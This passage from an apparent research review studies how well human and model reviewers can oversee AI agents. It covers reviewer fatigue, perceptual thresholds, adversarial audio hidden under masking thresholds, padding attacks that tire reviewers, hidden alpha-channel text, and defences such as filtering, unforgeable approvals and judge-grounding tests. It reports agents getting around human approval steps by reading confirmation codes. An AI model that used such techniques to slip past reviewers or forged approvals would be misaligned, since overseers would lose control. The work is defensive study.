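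Eye movements were also a weak sign of whether someone would catch a defect. People who fixed defects seemed to shift their gaze less often, but the pattern disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared successes and failures by the same person. Time was a better sign, with people spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This does not prove that slowing reviewers down would help, because people also spend time dealing with a defect after they find it.

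A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, people overseeing an agent that usually works well would be less careful nearly all the time.

These results concern code, where finding a defect takes reasoning even when the text is easy to read. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a person would see a faint mark on a page. They suggest that a reviewer who has seen the mark may still fail to work out what it means, and that asking reviewers how sure they are will not reveal this failure.

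### Judging what an agent can learn from screenshots

*PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) studied private information that AI models can extract from phone screenshots. In its human study, 16 people read about two fictional phone owners and viewed screenshots from an agent's work on each owner's phone. In one of the two sessions, the researchers had blurred private details that the agent did not need. Participants then rated whether the owner's information might be exposed in categories such as health and income.

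People agreed that there was a privacy risk overall in 13 of the 16 sessions with unaltered screenshots. But when they rated the risk to a particular attribute as low or uncertain, models still inferred that attribute correctly in 32% of cases. These were mostly interests, occupations and other facts that were not stated on the screen but that a model could infer from several clues.

The 32% measures judgement more than sight, because participants had read the owner's details beforehand and did not have to find them in the screenshots. It also includes cases where people said they were unsure, and in the other 68% the models failed to infer the attribute. Still, a person can see every icon and message on a phone and underestimate what a model will infer from them together.

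Only one of the recent studies of people and agents used content close to the limit of visibility. In *When Agents See Differently* (2026), none of 195 people spontaneously noticed faint text on a phone screen, and 37.1% of the 186 who answered a questionnaire still could not see it when told where to look.

### How much can one reviewer check?

Many agents depend on human reviewers, whose time is limited. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both systems to meet a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

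Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that sending a reviewer every request can be less safe than sending fewer, because routine requests use up the attention needed for dangerous ones. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer may be approving out of habit.

Turan tested the argument in a simulation with 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A program gives each action a risk score and sends those above a cut-off to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is:

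r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays. A dangerous action can get through if the program doesn't send it for review or if the reviewer approves it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
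|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, the reviewer did better when checking roughly two thirds of the actions than when checking all of them. But as Turan acknowledges, this follows largely from the formula, which assumes that reliability collapses after a fixed number of reviews. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, may recover after a break, and may tire much more slowly or quickly than the formula assumes. Turan calls for a study that measures how people's reliability changes as they review more actions.

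The argument still shows how rarity and fatigue can combine. Suppose a program with 80% hits and 20% false alarms screens the 1,000 web pages from the earlier example and passes its roughly 201 flags to Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25. The reviewer's reliability has fallen to 20% by the last 136 flags. If the altered page is flagged and is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, the reviewer catches it 38% of the time. Since the program sometimes misses the page, the two together catch it only 30% of the time. These figures depend on an invented curve, but any curve that falls steeply within 200 reviews would support a similar warning.

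Fatigue is hard to recognise from approvals alone. A reviewer who objects less and less often may be tiring, or the agent may be getting better. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether the reviewer still catches them.

An attacker could also tire the reviewer by surrounding one harmful action with harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the program sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the harmful one approved 40% of the time. When the program sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. The reviewer then began to tire, and with about 250 the attack succeeded as often as it did when the program sent 88%.

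## Are the limits different for sound and video?

Most experiments on what reviewers perceive use still images, which stay on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Sounds and video frames pass quickly, so the limits of what people can perceive also depend on timing. Researchers have measured those limits thoroughly with simple tones and flickering lights, but few have tested what people notice in altered recordings.

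### The range of human hearing

The absolute threshold of hearing is the level at which a person detects a pure tone in a stated share of trials, with no other sound present. Sound level is measured in decibels, and each additional 20 decibels means ten times the sound pressure. Zero decibels is roughly the level of the quietest tone that a young person with healthy ears can hear at 1,000 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

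The threshold depends heavily on pitch. Audio engineers often use an approximation by the acoustician Ernst Terhardt, in which f is the frequency in thousands of hertz:

T(f) = 3.64 f^(−0.8) − 6.5 e^(−0.6(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴

The formula gives a threshold of about 83 decibels at 20 Hz, 23 at 100 Hz, 3 at 1,000 Hz, −5 at 3,300 Hz and 66 at 16,000 Hz. A sound file has no fixed playback level, so whether a faint sound in it exceeds the threshold depends on the reviewer's volume setting.

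*Normative Data of Extended High Frequency Audiometry in Normal Hearing Subjects* (Luengrungrus, Thanawirattananit and Teeramatwanich, 2024) gives the human hearing range as 20 to 20,000 Hz. The upper limit falls with age. *Extended high-frequency audiometry in older adults* tested 334 people aged 60 and over and found that more than 93% of ears responded at frequencies up to 11,250 Hz, with fewer responding at 12,500 and 14,000 Hz. The study excluded people who could not hear at least three of the high frequencies, so older reviewers in general probably hear less. In *Effects of Age and Noise Exposure on Proxy Measures of Cochlear Synaptopathy*, many older listeners' hearing thresholds at 16,000 Hz reached the test's maximum of 85 decibels.

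Models can receive a narrower range of sound frequencies than people hear. Speech is often recorded at 16,000 samples per second. Each cycle of a sound wave needs at least two samples, so these recordings contain nothing above 8,000 Hz. A person in the room may hear a high whistle that is missing from the model's input.

### How one sound hides another

In simultaneous masking, a loud sound hides a quieter one played at the same time, especially if their frequencies are close. Noise hides tones better than tones hide noise. As a rough guide, a narrow band of noise at 80 decibels can hide a tone of up to about 76 decibels at the center of the band, while a tone at 80 decibels can hide noise only up to about 56 decibels.

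A sound can also mask another that comes shortly before or after it. *PsyAcoustX*, a software package for hearing research, measures this with a 10-millisecond tone and a 50-millisecond burst of noise at 70 decibels. In forward masking, the noise comes first. *Auditory Time-Frequency Masking for Spectrally and Temporally Maximally-Compact Stimuli* cites experiments in which sounds lasting 100 to 500 milliseconds still masked other sounds 100 milliseconds or more after the first had ended. Very short sounds mask others for much less time. In backward masking, the noise follows the tone, and the effect may come partly from the listener confusing the two.

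MP3 compression relies on these effects. For each short stretch of a recording, the software estimates a masking threshold, the level at each frequency below which people would not hear an added sound. It then stores the recording less precisely wherever the resulting errors should stay below that level. *Imperio* (2019) explains that adversarial audio researchers adopted the same thresholds to limit audible changes.

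Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, state the condition as:

p_δ(k) ≤ θ_x(k) for every frequency k

Here p_δ is the level of the change and θ_x is the masking threshold of the original recording x. The strongest part of the original is set to 96 decibels, which assumes fairly loud playback. The limit rises and falls with the content, as human thresholds do, so it has a much better basis in perception than a fixed limit such as 8/255.

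### Listening tests in 2018 and 2019

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) had 22 people listen through headphones in a soundproofed room and write down what they heard. The listeners got 12.59% of the words wrong in the original recordings and 12.61% in the altered ones, and nobody made out the sentence that the speech recogniser had transcribed instead.

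In the second test, 30 people rated the sound quality of altered clips against the original, and the researchers excluded three for unreliable ratings. Listeners usually rated the original higher, so they could hear a difference even though they could still understand the words. Even the strictest setting left some of the added sound above the masking thresholds, so this result does not prove that the thresholds were wrong.

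Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and removed three who failed simple checks. Each person did one of three tests and could replay the clips. The table compares clips made using the masking threshold with clips made by an earlier method without it.

| Test | With masking threshold | Earlier method | Expected if the change were inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip: hears background noise | 23% | 66% | 19% |
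| Two clips: picks the original | 66% | 82% | 50% |
| Two clips: says they differ | 24% | 76% | 15% |

The masking threshold clearly helped. When listeners heard only one clip, the difference between 23% and 19% could be due to chance and corresponds to a d-prime of only about 0.1. When they also had the original, their choices correspond to a d-prime of about 0.6. The single-clip test is closer to an overseer's task, though it asked about noise, not tampering.

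However, listeners heard noise in 83% of the clips designed to keep working after simulated room echoes, although Qin and colleagues had again used the masking threshold to reduce the audible change. In the same test, listeners heard noise in only 6% of the clean clips, down from 19% before. The researchers suggest that the obviously noisy examples made clean clips easier to recognise. False-alarm rates can therefore depend on what else a reviewer has just heard.

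People can also notice that something is wrong without knowing what. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) tested six clips on listeners. Between 32% and 56% of them heard something abnormal, depending on the clip, but none heard the phrase that the machine recognised. The paper cites an earlier study of altered songs, in which about 65% of participants noticed strange noises and 2.2% realised that the lyrics had changed.

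Transcription tests can underestimate what people hear. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) re-examined spoken commands that machines recognise but people reportedly hear as meaningless noise. People who could not transcribe the commands could often still tell them from similar sounds that contained no speech.

### Tests with newer audio models

Recent listening tests use different tasks. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), five people identified the ordinary spoken content of 66 altered clips in all 330 judgements. The words were therefore clear, but the participants did not have to say whether they heard anything else.

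In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), 15 audio researchers with good equipment tried to tell altered from unaltered speech in 12 pairs of clips. Their average accuracy was not significantly above 50%, though individual results varied a lot. According to the paper, a less cautious statistical test might have found a difference.

*GhostWord* (2026) reports that 20 people picked the altered word in a clip 42.4% of the time when choosing from three words or "None", which the paper calls only modestly above guessing. Every clip was altered, so "None" was always wrong. How often people actually heard the change depends on how they answered when they heard nothing. They heard it about 23% of the time if they then guessed at random among all four answers, or 42% of the time if they then chose "None".

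*From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested sound between 5 and 20 Hz. Listeners rated how audible it was from 1 (least audible) to 7. Across 112 sets of ratings, it averaged 1.33, compared with 1.17 for clean audio and at least 3.75 for other methods. People can hear such low frequencies if they are loud enough, but ordinary headphones and speakers barely reproduce them, so the ratings may partly reflect the listeners' equipment. The researchers simulated what a microphone would pick up rather than playing the sound in a real room.

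*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) has the most informative design. Its videos had an added voice suggesting a wrong answer, and 16 people judged 30 of them at seven volumes. The table compares their judgements with the answers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model.

| Relative volume | People noticed the voice | People understood every word | Model gave the suggested answer |
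|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | Not tested | Not tested | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

Noticing a voice and understanding it have very different thresholds. At the lowest volume in the table, the model's answers shifted by 3.6 percentage points, although most people did not notice the voice. That shift could have come from the videos in which the voice was easiest to hear, so it does not prove that unnoticed speech affected the model.

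People hear some things better than models do. In *MRMAD* (2026), three experts answered about 99% of questions about degraded recordings correctly, and three non-experts answered between 81% and 94%. All the models tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse.

### Flicker and brief pictures

Temporal contrast sensitivity describes how faint a flicker people can see at each speed. It falls as the flicker speeds up beyond about 8 cycles per second. The light looks steady above the flicker fusion threshold, which is usually between 50 and 90 cycles per second for strong, bright flicker.

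Flicker fusion cannot hide a change in ordinary video. At 30 frames per second, the fastest flicker is 15 cycles per second, because each cycle needs one light frame and one dark frame, and that is too slow for the flicker to fuse into steady light. If a viewer misses a single odd frame, the more likely reason is that it was brief and other frames followed it.

At 30 frames per second, one video frame lasts about 33 milliseconds. Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, showed 17 people streams of 11 pictures and asked whether any picture was a face. D-prime, a measure of detection sensitivity, was 3.58 at 34 milliseconds per picture and 1.95 at 17 milliseconds. An unbiased observer with those scores would be correct about 96% and 84% of the time.

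These viewers knew they were looking for a face. *Rapid visual categorization is not guided by early salience-based selection* cites an experiment by Potter and colleagues in which viewers did not know the target in advance. When the target was present, they correctly reported it about 60% of the time at 13 milliseconds per picture and 73% at 80 milliseconds. They were also right on 75% of the trials without a target. These results correspond to a d-prime of about 0.9 at 13 milliseconds and 1.3 at 80 milliseconds.

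Whether people see a brief picture also depends on the picture that follows, which can mask it. According to *Exploring website gist through rapid serial visual presentation*, leaving a picture unmasked helps viewers about as much as showing it for an extra 100 milliseconds. *Prelude to Passion* used masked pictures lasting 33 milliseconds because earlier studies had found that people did not consciously see them. At 40 milliseconds, some people began to recognise pictures. Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*, found that 36 people detected a named type of object better than chance even at 13 milliseconds, but they cite a study in which stronger masks removed this ability. A single video frame is therefore close to the limit, and an overseer who is not expecting it could easily miss it.

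### What a model gets at one frame per second

Many video models receive only a sample of the frames. Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Frequency Trap*, gave Gemini 3.6 Flash one frame per second and Qwen3-VL two. *The Escalator Problem* (2025) gives the example of a model limited to 64 frames, which would receive about one frame every five seconds from a five-minute video.

If frames are evenly spaced and an event starts at a random moment, the chance that at least one frame captures it is:

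P = min(1, d × r)

Here d is the length of the event in seconds and r is the number of sampled frames per second.

| Length of event | 1 frame per second | 2 frames per second | 64 frames in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 second (one frame) | 3% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 seconds | 50% | 100% | 11% |
| 2 seconds | 100% | 100% | 43% |

Suppose a warning appears for half a second, or 15 frames, in a video that runs at 30 frames per second. A person watching at normal speed can easily see it, but a model that samples one frame per second has only a 50% chance of receiving it. Now suppose an odd picture fills a single frame of a one-minute video. It is on screen for 33 milliseconds, as 1 of the 1,800 frames shown to the viewer. If the model happens to sample that frame, the picture is 1 of the 60 images it receives.

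More frames do not fully solve the problem. Baskar and colleagues had Gemini count events in simple 24-second videos, and it never counted brief blinks reliably. Its accuracy in counting a ball's bounces rose from 19.6% to 29.3% at four frames per second, and to 68.6% when the researchers supplied frames centred on each bounce.

Some content is visible only in motion. In *Time Blindness* (2025), three people recognised such content more than 95% of the time at 20 to 30 frames per second, 59.4% of the time at 10, and never at one. The models tested, including GPT-4o, scored zero at every frame rate.

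### Quality scores for sound and video

Hammou and colleagues tested video measures against human thresholds for flicker, but none of the studies of altered audio described here tested audio scores in a comparable way.

Audio researchers often report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the original with the energy of the change and does not account for masking. In the study by Schönherr and colleagues, listeners rated clips with the strictest masking setting slightly higher, if anything, than clips with a looser one, even though their lower SNR (19.4 against 21.8 decibels) would suggest worse sound. *Dompteur* (2021) used a version of SNR as a stand-in for perceived quality and then checked the clips with a listening test, but that test ranked quality, not the point at which people first hear a change.

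There is much less evidence for sound and video than for still images. The SCOOTER image study had 346 participants, while several of the recent audio tests had 20 or fewer. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) tested ten models but did not measure whether people could detect the alterations.

### Transcripts, fast playback and thumbnails

Reviewers often check recordings without playing them in full at normal speed. A transcript leaves out background sounds and tone of voice, but *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that saying the same words differently can change a model's response.

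A transcript can also reveal what a listener would miss. In the test by Schönherr and colleagues, people wrote down the original words while the machine transcribed a different sentence. A reviewer reading that machine's transcript would have seen the different sentence, but a transcript from another system might have contained only the original words.

When a video plays at double speed, a frame that lasted 33 milliseconds lasts 17, and a player that drops every other frame to keep up may not show it at all. Thumbnails leave out far more. If there is one thumbnail every ten seconds, a half-second event has a 5% chance of appearing, and the reviewer sees at most a tenth of the frames that a model receives at one frame per second.

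A written summary depends on what the model noticed and how well it reports what it noticed. When Baskar and colleagues gave Gemini four frames per second, 28.3% of its answers had the right number of bounces but a list of times that did not match the video well. A reviewer who checked only the total would have found nothing wrong with these answers. Some of the mismatch may be poor timing, since a reported time had to fall within a second of the real bounce, or an eighth of a second for the fastest bounces.

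## Can tools bring the reviewer's view closer to the model's?

A reviewer who works from a transcript or a strip of thumbnails sees less than the model received. Tools can narrow this gap by showing the reviewer more or by giving the model less. They can also filter content and secure approvals outside the agent's control, or add a second model as a reviewer. Most of these tools help when the reviewer could not see the content or did not look at it, but they help much less when the reviewer sees a problem and misjudges it, or approves out of habit.

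### Showing the reviewer what the model received

The simplest tool saves the exact image the model received, after any resizing or cropping, and displays it beside the page. The reviewer can then find text that was outside their own window and tell when the model could not have read something. On OpenAI's "low" setting, the small print on the shopping page is less than 2 pixels tall. A reviewer who saw how blurred it was in the saved image would know that the agent had not read the sizing advice there.

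Faint content needs further treatment. Men, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, tested three aids on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw an original photograph between two other versions and chose the version closer to it. The aids were:

- Amplification, which doubled the difference between each pixel and the matching pixel in the original.
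- Zoom, which cropped the picture to half its width and height and enlarged the rest to fill the space.
- Flicker, which alternated each version with the original eight times a second. Workers then chose the side that flickered more.

| Aids | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 2.3 seconds |
| Amplification | 80% | 2.2 seconds |
| Zoom | 80% | 2.2 seconds |
| Amplification and zoom | 78% | 2.1 seconds |
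| Flicker | 85% | 2.2 seconds |
| Zoom and flicker | 88% | 2.0 seconds |
| All three | 86% | 2.0 seconds |

Flicker was the most helpful aid, and the aids helped most with tiny changes. When one version was identical to the original and the other differed by a quarter of a just-noticeable difference, workers were right 52% of the time without aids (a d-prime of about 0.07) and 88% with all three (about 1.7). Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, report that an international standard for testing compressed images, ISO/IEC 29170-3, now includes comparisons that use these aids.

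All three aids worked on comparisons with an original, which an overseer usually lacks. Software can sometimes supply a substitute, such as an earlier screenshot of the same page, which would show that a price had changed from $19 to $29. *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) describes a button that switches between two versions in the same place on the screen, which takes less eye movement and memory than looking back and forth between two pictures. A program can also mark every changed pixel, which helps a reviewer who would otherwise look elsewhere.

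However, web pages often change for harmless reasons, and people who expect differences tend to report them even when there are none. In another experiment by Men and colleagues, workers rated how distorted a picture was compared with the original. When the two were identical, the average rating was still slightly worse than "perceptible but not annoying". The researchers suspect that workers hesitated to say they saw no difference because nearly every other picture was distorted.

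When there is no original to compare against, software can exaggerate how far each pixel differs from its surroundings. A mark at grey level 129 on a background of 128 has a contrast of about 0.8%. Multiplying the difference by ten moves the mark to level 138 and raises its contrast to about 8%, which is easy to see. The same treatment would turn much of a knitted jumper into black and white speckle, so the method works best on plain areas such as margins.

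Another option is to prepare the content beforehand. *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (2026) describes a way to treat videos so that later face manipulation produces obvious purple marks. People recognised 91% of manipulated videos with this protection and 57% of those without it. False alarms on genuine videos also rose, from 0.8% to 3.3%, but d-prime still increased from about 2.6 to 3.2. The treatment could protect a company's own recordings, but not a web page written by a stranger.

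The workers in Men and colleagues' study answered slightly faster with the aids, but each was looking at a small picture. The example screenshot contains about 170 pieces of the size their zoom tool displayed. At two seconds per piece, checking them all would take almost six minutes. A reviewer with a large monitor could view bigger pieces, but would have more to search in each one. Detailed inspection therefore makes more sense for pages that something else has already flagged.

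Reviewers may also need practice to read enhanced views. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* explains that many objects look very different in an X-ray image than in reality, so airport screeners need training when they start and at intervals afterwards. A reviewer would probably have similar trouble with an amplified screenshot at first.

### Giving the model less

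A developer can instead shrink or filter the image before the model receives it, so that there is less for the reviewer to miss. Halving the width and height replaces each block of four pixels with their average. A checkerboard of single pixels 8 levels above and below the background disappears, and random noise of 8 levels shrinks to about 4. But a faint stripe 16 pixels wide narrows to 8 pixels and keeps the same contrast. Shrinking removes fine detail, but much of what people miss is faint or in a part of the image they did not look at.

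Reducing the number of grey levels seems better suited to faint marks, but it can also erase them. Suppose a filter divides the 256 levels into groups of eight and gives every pixel in a group the same value. A mark at level 131 on a background of 130 vanishes because both are in the group from 128 to 135. A mark at 128 on a background of 127 is in a different group from its background, so the filter increases the difference from one level to eight.

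Filtering can also remove details that the agent needs. If a developer shrinks the example screenshot to half its size, its 12-pixel print becomes 6 pixels tall. The models in Vohra and Xu's letter test could read half the codes at 4 to 6 pixels on images of about this size, so some would begin to struggle. At a third of the original size, the print would be 4 pixels tall, and most of the models would fail on at least half the codes. Mild filtering therefore leaves most visible content in place, and strong filtering makes the agent worse at reading ordinary pages.

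A filter that works on existing attacks may also fail once attackers know about it. Negi and Beshane (2026) recount in *PerceptFence* how researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and later broke thirteen other defences, using attacks designed for each one. A filter also does nothing if the agent can open the original file with code, as Gemini did in the tests by Singh and colleagues.

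### Filtering a shared screen

PerceptFence is a design for removing selected content from a shared screen before it reaches an AI assistant. It has separate controls for what the assistant may observe, keep in memory and say. If a screen showed a support ticket, a password-like key and an instruction to reveal the key, the first control would pass on the ticket number and replace the key and the instruction with labels. The second would keep the key out of memory, and the third would block any answer containing it.

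Negi and Beshane have built only part of this. Their program handles made-up examples and has no live screen capture, no memory between sessions and no connection to an outside model. They tested the filter on 480 artificial screens of the kind a software engineer might share. Text-recognition software read each screen, and the filter worked on that text.

The screens contained 1,560 secrets and pieces of personal information. The text-recognition software garbled 592 of them beyond recovery, so Negi and Beshane excluded these instead of counting them as successes. Of the remaining 968, PerceptFence removed 92%, while Microsoft's Presidio removed 58% and the secret scanner gitleaks removed 18%. The 92% applies only to text that the text-recognition software could read, and a multimodal model might be able to read some of the other 592.

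On three types of screen that the developers had not used to write the rules, PerceptFence removed 97% of the secrets but kept only 76% of the harmless details needed for the task. It deleted one server's address all 45 times it appeared, so the assistant would have been little use to an engineer asking for help with that server.

A separate test used disguised text, such as secrets with invisible characters inserted or written in another encoding. The filter caught 40% overall, but 15% when its rules did not cover the disguise, where Presidio caught 24%. The complete system caught no more than the filter alone, so this test gave no evidence that the controls on memory and output add protection. The design does not cover a compromised operating system, and Negi and Beshane did not test attackers who adapt to the filter.

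Filtering out content before it reaches the model prevents that content from influencing the model, whether or not the reviewer notices it. But the filter also creates a perception gap in the other direction, because the reviewer sees the whole screen while the model sees labels. The reviewer would need to see the filtered version of the screen to understand a strange answer.

### Approvals that the agent cannot forge

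An approval step is useless if the agent can complete it without the person. If a service emails a confirmation code and the agent can read the email, the agent can approve its own request. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on many leading models could get around approval steps in this general way. I-HITL stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning the agent cannot take the approval away from the human.

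Their definition requires that the service accept an approval that an honest person gives, and that no adversary can get it to accept an action the person did not approve. They prove that no system can meet both requirements if everything between the person and the service passes through a computer that the agent controls, because the agent could imitate whatever the person would have sent.

The solution is a trusted device outside the agent's control. The device needs at least one protected link with the person, so that either it can show the person something the agent cannot read, or the person can send it something the agent cannot forge. It also needs such a link with the service. Many familiar security tools don't meet these requirements. A typical hardware security key has a button that software cannot press but no screen, so the agent's computer could display one action while the person's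 button press approves another.

Countersign is a prototype for Android phones, iPhones and Ledger hardware wallets. The Android version displays the action, the person confirms it with a biometric check such as a fingerprint, and secure hardware in the phone signs the approval. The service then checks the signature, the app and the state of the operating system. The iPhone version has to assume that nobody has tampered with the operating system.

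Countersign guarantees that the device displayed a request and the person confirmed it, but not that the request was clear or that the person read it. Breckenridge and colleagues explicitly exclude the wording of requests, misunderstandings, habitual approval and the choice of which actions need approval. In the T-shirt example, a request worded as "one white T-shirt, size large" gives the user a good chance to notice the wrong size, but one worded only as "approve this order" would produce an equally valid signature. Even when the request is clear, I-HITL ensures only that a person is asked, so a tired reviewer could still approve the wrong size.

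### A model as second reviewer

A second model can check every page without getting tired. In the SCOOTER study, GPT-4o flagged most of the altered images. Developers also use models as judges to score other models' work. A judge that supervises an agent's response to images has to use the images themselves, because a fluent written explanation can be wrong about what they show.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, examined a common test of whether a judge reads the chart it is given. Suppose a bar in the chart is at 60, but a written solution says it is at 40. A judge that reads the chart should reject the solution. The tester then changes the bar to 40, leaves the text unchanged and asks again. The judge should now accept the solution.

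Their test, GroundJudge, turns this into a grounding score:

grounding = P(verdict changes after the edit) − P(verdict changes after re-encoding)

Re-encoding saves the image again without changing its content, so the second term measures how often the verdict changes when the content hasn't. A judge that ignores images scores 0, and one that is always correct scores 1.

A judge can also score near 0 because it looked at the image and did not register the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the perceptibility confound. To separate the two explanations, they add a detection rate, which uses only the original image:

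detection = P(judge scores the correct text above the text with the visual error)

If the two texts are equally plausible on their own, a judge that ignores the image can succeed at most half the time. A detection rate reliably above 50% is therefore evidence that the judge uses the image, even if its grounding score is low.

With some further assumptions, the two measures also show how many edits a judge missed. Let r be the share of original images in which the judge reads the important detail correctly, r′ the same share for edited images, and f the share of verdicts that change after re-encoding. Detection then equals r, and grounding equals r′ − f, so:

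r − r′ = detection − grounding − f

The researchers tested nine judges on four sets of questions about charts, figures, maps and misleading images. The table shows each judge's averages, with r − r′ in the last column.

| Judge | Detection | Grounding | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
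| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.46 |

On the two larger question sets (100 and 104 items), every judge's detection rate was higher than its grounding score. Six of the 36 combinations of judge and question set had a grounding score below 0.20 but a detection rate above 50%. Someone using 0.20 as the cut-off would have concluded that these judges ignored the image.

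The clearest case was Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA, a set of 22 questions about maps of US states. The model preferred the correct text every time, a detection rate of 1.00, but its grounding score was 0.00. The texts may have given some answers away, since judges without the image scored up to 64% on these questions, still far below the model's 100%.

Llama may not have missed all the edits either. In a follow-up experiment, Khanbayov and Kurban asked some of the judges directly what they saw, and found that on ScienceQA, the cut-off for turning a judge's score into a verdict could hide a change in the score. This cut-off could partly explain Llama's zero. The formula for missed edits is also less reliable for yes-or-no details, which made up two of the four question sets, including one of the larger ones.

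A good result on either measure does not guarantee good supervision. When the judges had to choose the best of several answers about charts, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 had a low grounding score but picked a visually wrong answer 11% of the time, the lowest rate reported. VisualPRM-8B did so 42% of the time. Most of the judges are a generation or more behind the best current models. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest of the nine, did best on both measures, so newer judges may well do better.

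### Could the overseer have seen the test item?

The same confound affects tests of human reviewers. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how airports insert stored pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. This makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. A company could test its reviewers similarly by planting altered pages among the ones they check.

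If reviewers catch only 30% of the planted pages, the company cannot tell from this figure whether they overlooked the alterations or could not see them. It should also show reviewers the same alterations on the same screens, tell them where to look and ask what they see. If they now recognise 95%, the problem is probably attention, time or how rarely altered pages appear. If they recognise only 35%, the alterations are too hard to see, and better displays would help more than a reminder to be careful. These figures are invented, but *When Agents See Differently*, a study of faint text on a phone screen, did ask people both questions.

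A test of any overseer should therefore report both how often the overseer catches planted items during normal work and how often it can perceive them when asked directly. Excluding items that nobody could perceive gives a fairer measure of attention, but an estimate of how much gets past the overseer should include them.

### When the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

A second model adds less protection if it fails on the same images as the agent. Suppose altered pages mislead the agent 10 times in 1,000, and the second model misses 20% of alterations. About 2 of the 10 will get through if the two models' errors are independent, but all 10 could if the second model uses the same image encoder and misreads the same pages.

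The GroundJudge study did not measure how often models make the same mistakes, but earlier findings it cites suggest some overlap. Most errors by model judges are perceptual, and models often answer based on what the text makes likely instead of what the image shows. Attacks can also carry over between models. In Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment, small changes designed for some neural networks usually swayed a different network but had little effect on people.

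People and models may work better together than two similar models would, because they can judge the same image differently. In the SCOOTER study, for example, GPT-4o and people disagreed about whether the subtlest altered images looked real. A developer choosing a second reviewer should test it on the pages that mislead the agent, since its average score on other images is a poor guide to whether it would catch those pages.

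## Should oversight threat models be built on measured perceptual limits?

A developer who counts human review as a safeguard has to assume something about what the reviewer will see, and in many threat models that assumption isn't based on any measurement. Shi and colleagues, for example, define an attack in which a page passes human review because it stays within the reviewers' perceptual limit. In one case, the image file for a cookie banner carries a false claim, "all cookies are strictly necessary", in its alpha channel, the layer that records transparency. A reviewer sees an ordinary banner, while a model that reads the channel receives the claim. Attacks that change visible pixels need a vision experiment to test whether reviewers would notice, but this one doesn't, because the screen never shows the claim.

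Measured limits can show that a reviewer had no chance of seeing something. They are much weaker evidence of what a reviewer will catch.

### What a measurement adds

Other people can check a measured limit, but nobody can disprove the statement "this text is imperceptible", because it leaves out who is looking and at what. A testable version, which a few volunteers could settle in an afternoon, would be that people with 20/20 vision, 60 centimetres from a 27-inch monitor, cannot read this text in a preview window 10 centimetres wide, even when they know where it is.

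The longer statement also makes explicit the developer's assumption that the user sees only the preview. Most people could read the same letters at full size, so the statement no longer holds if the user opens the page. A developer who notices this can enlarge the preview, which is easier than training every user to be more careful.

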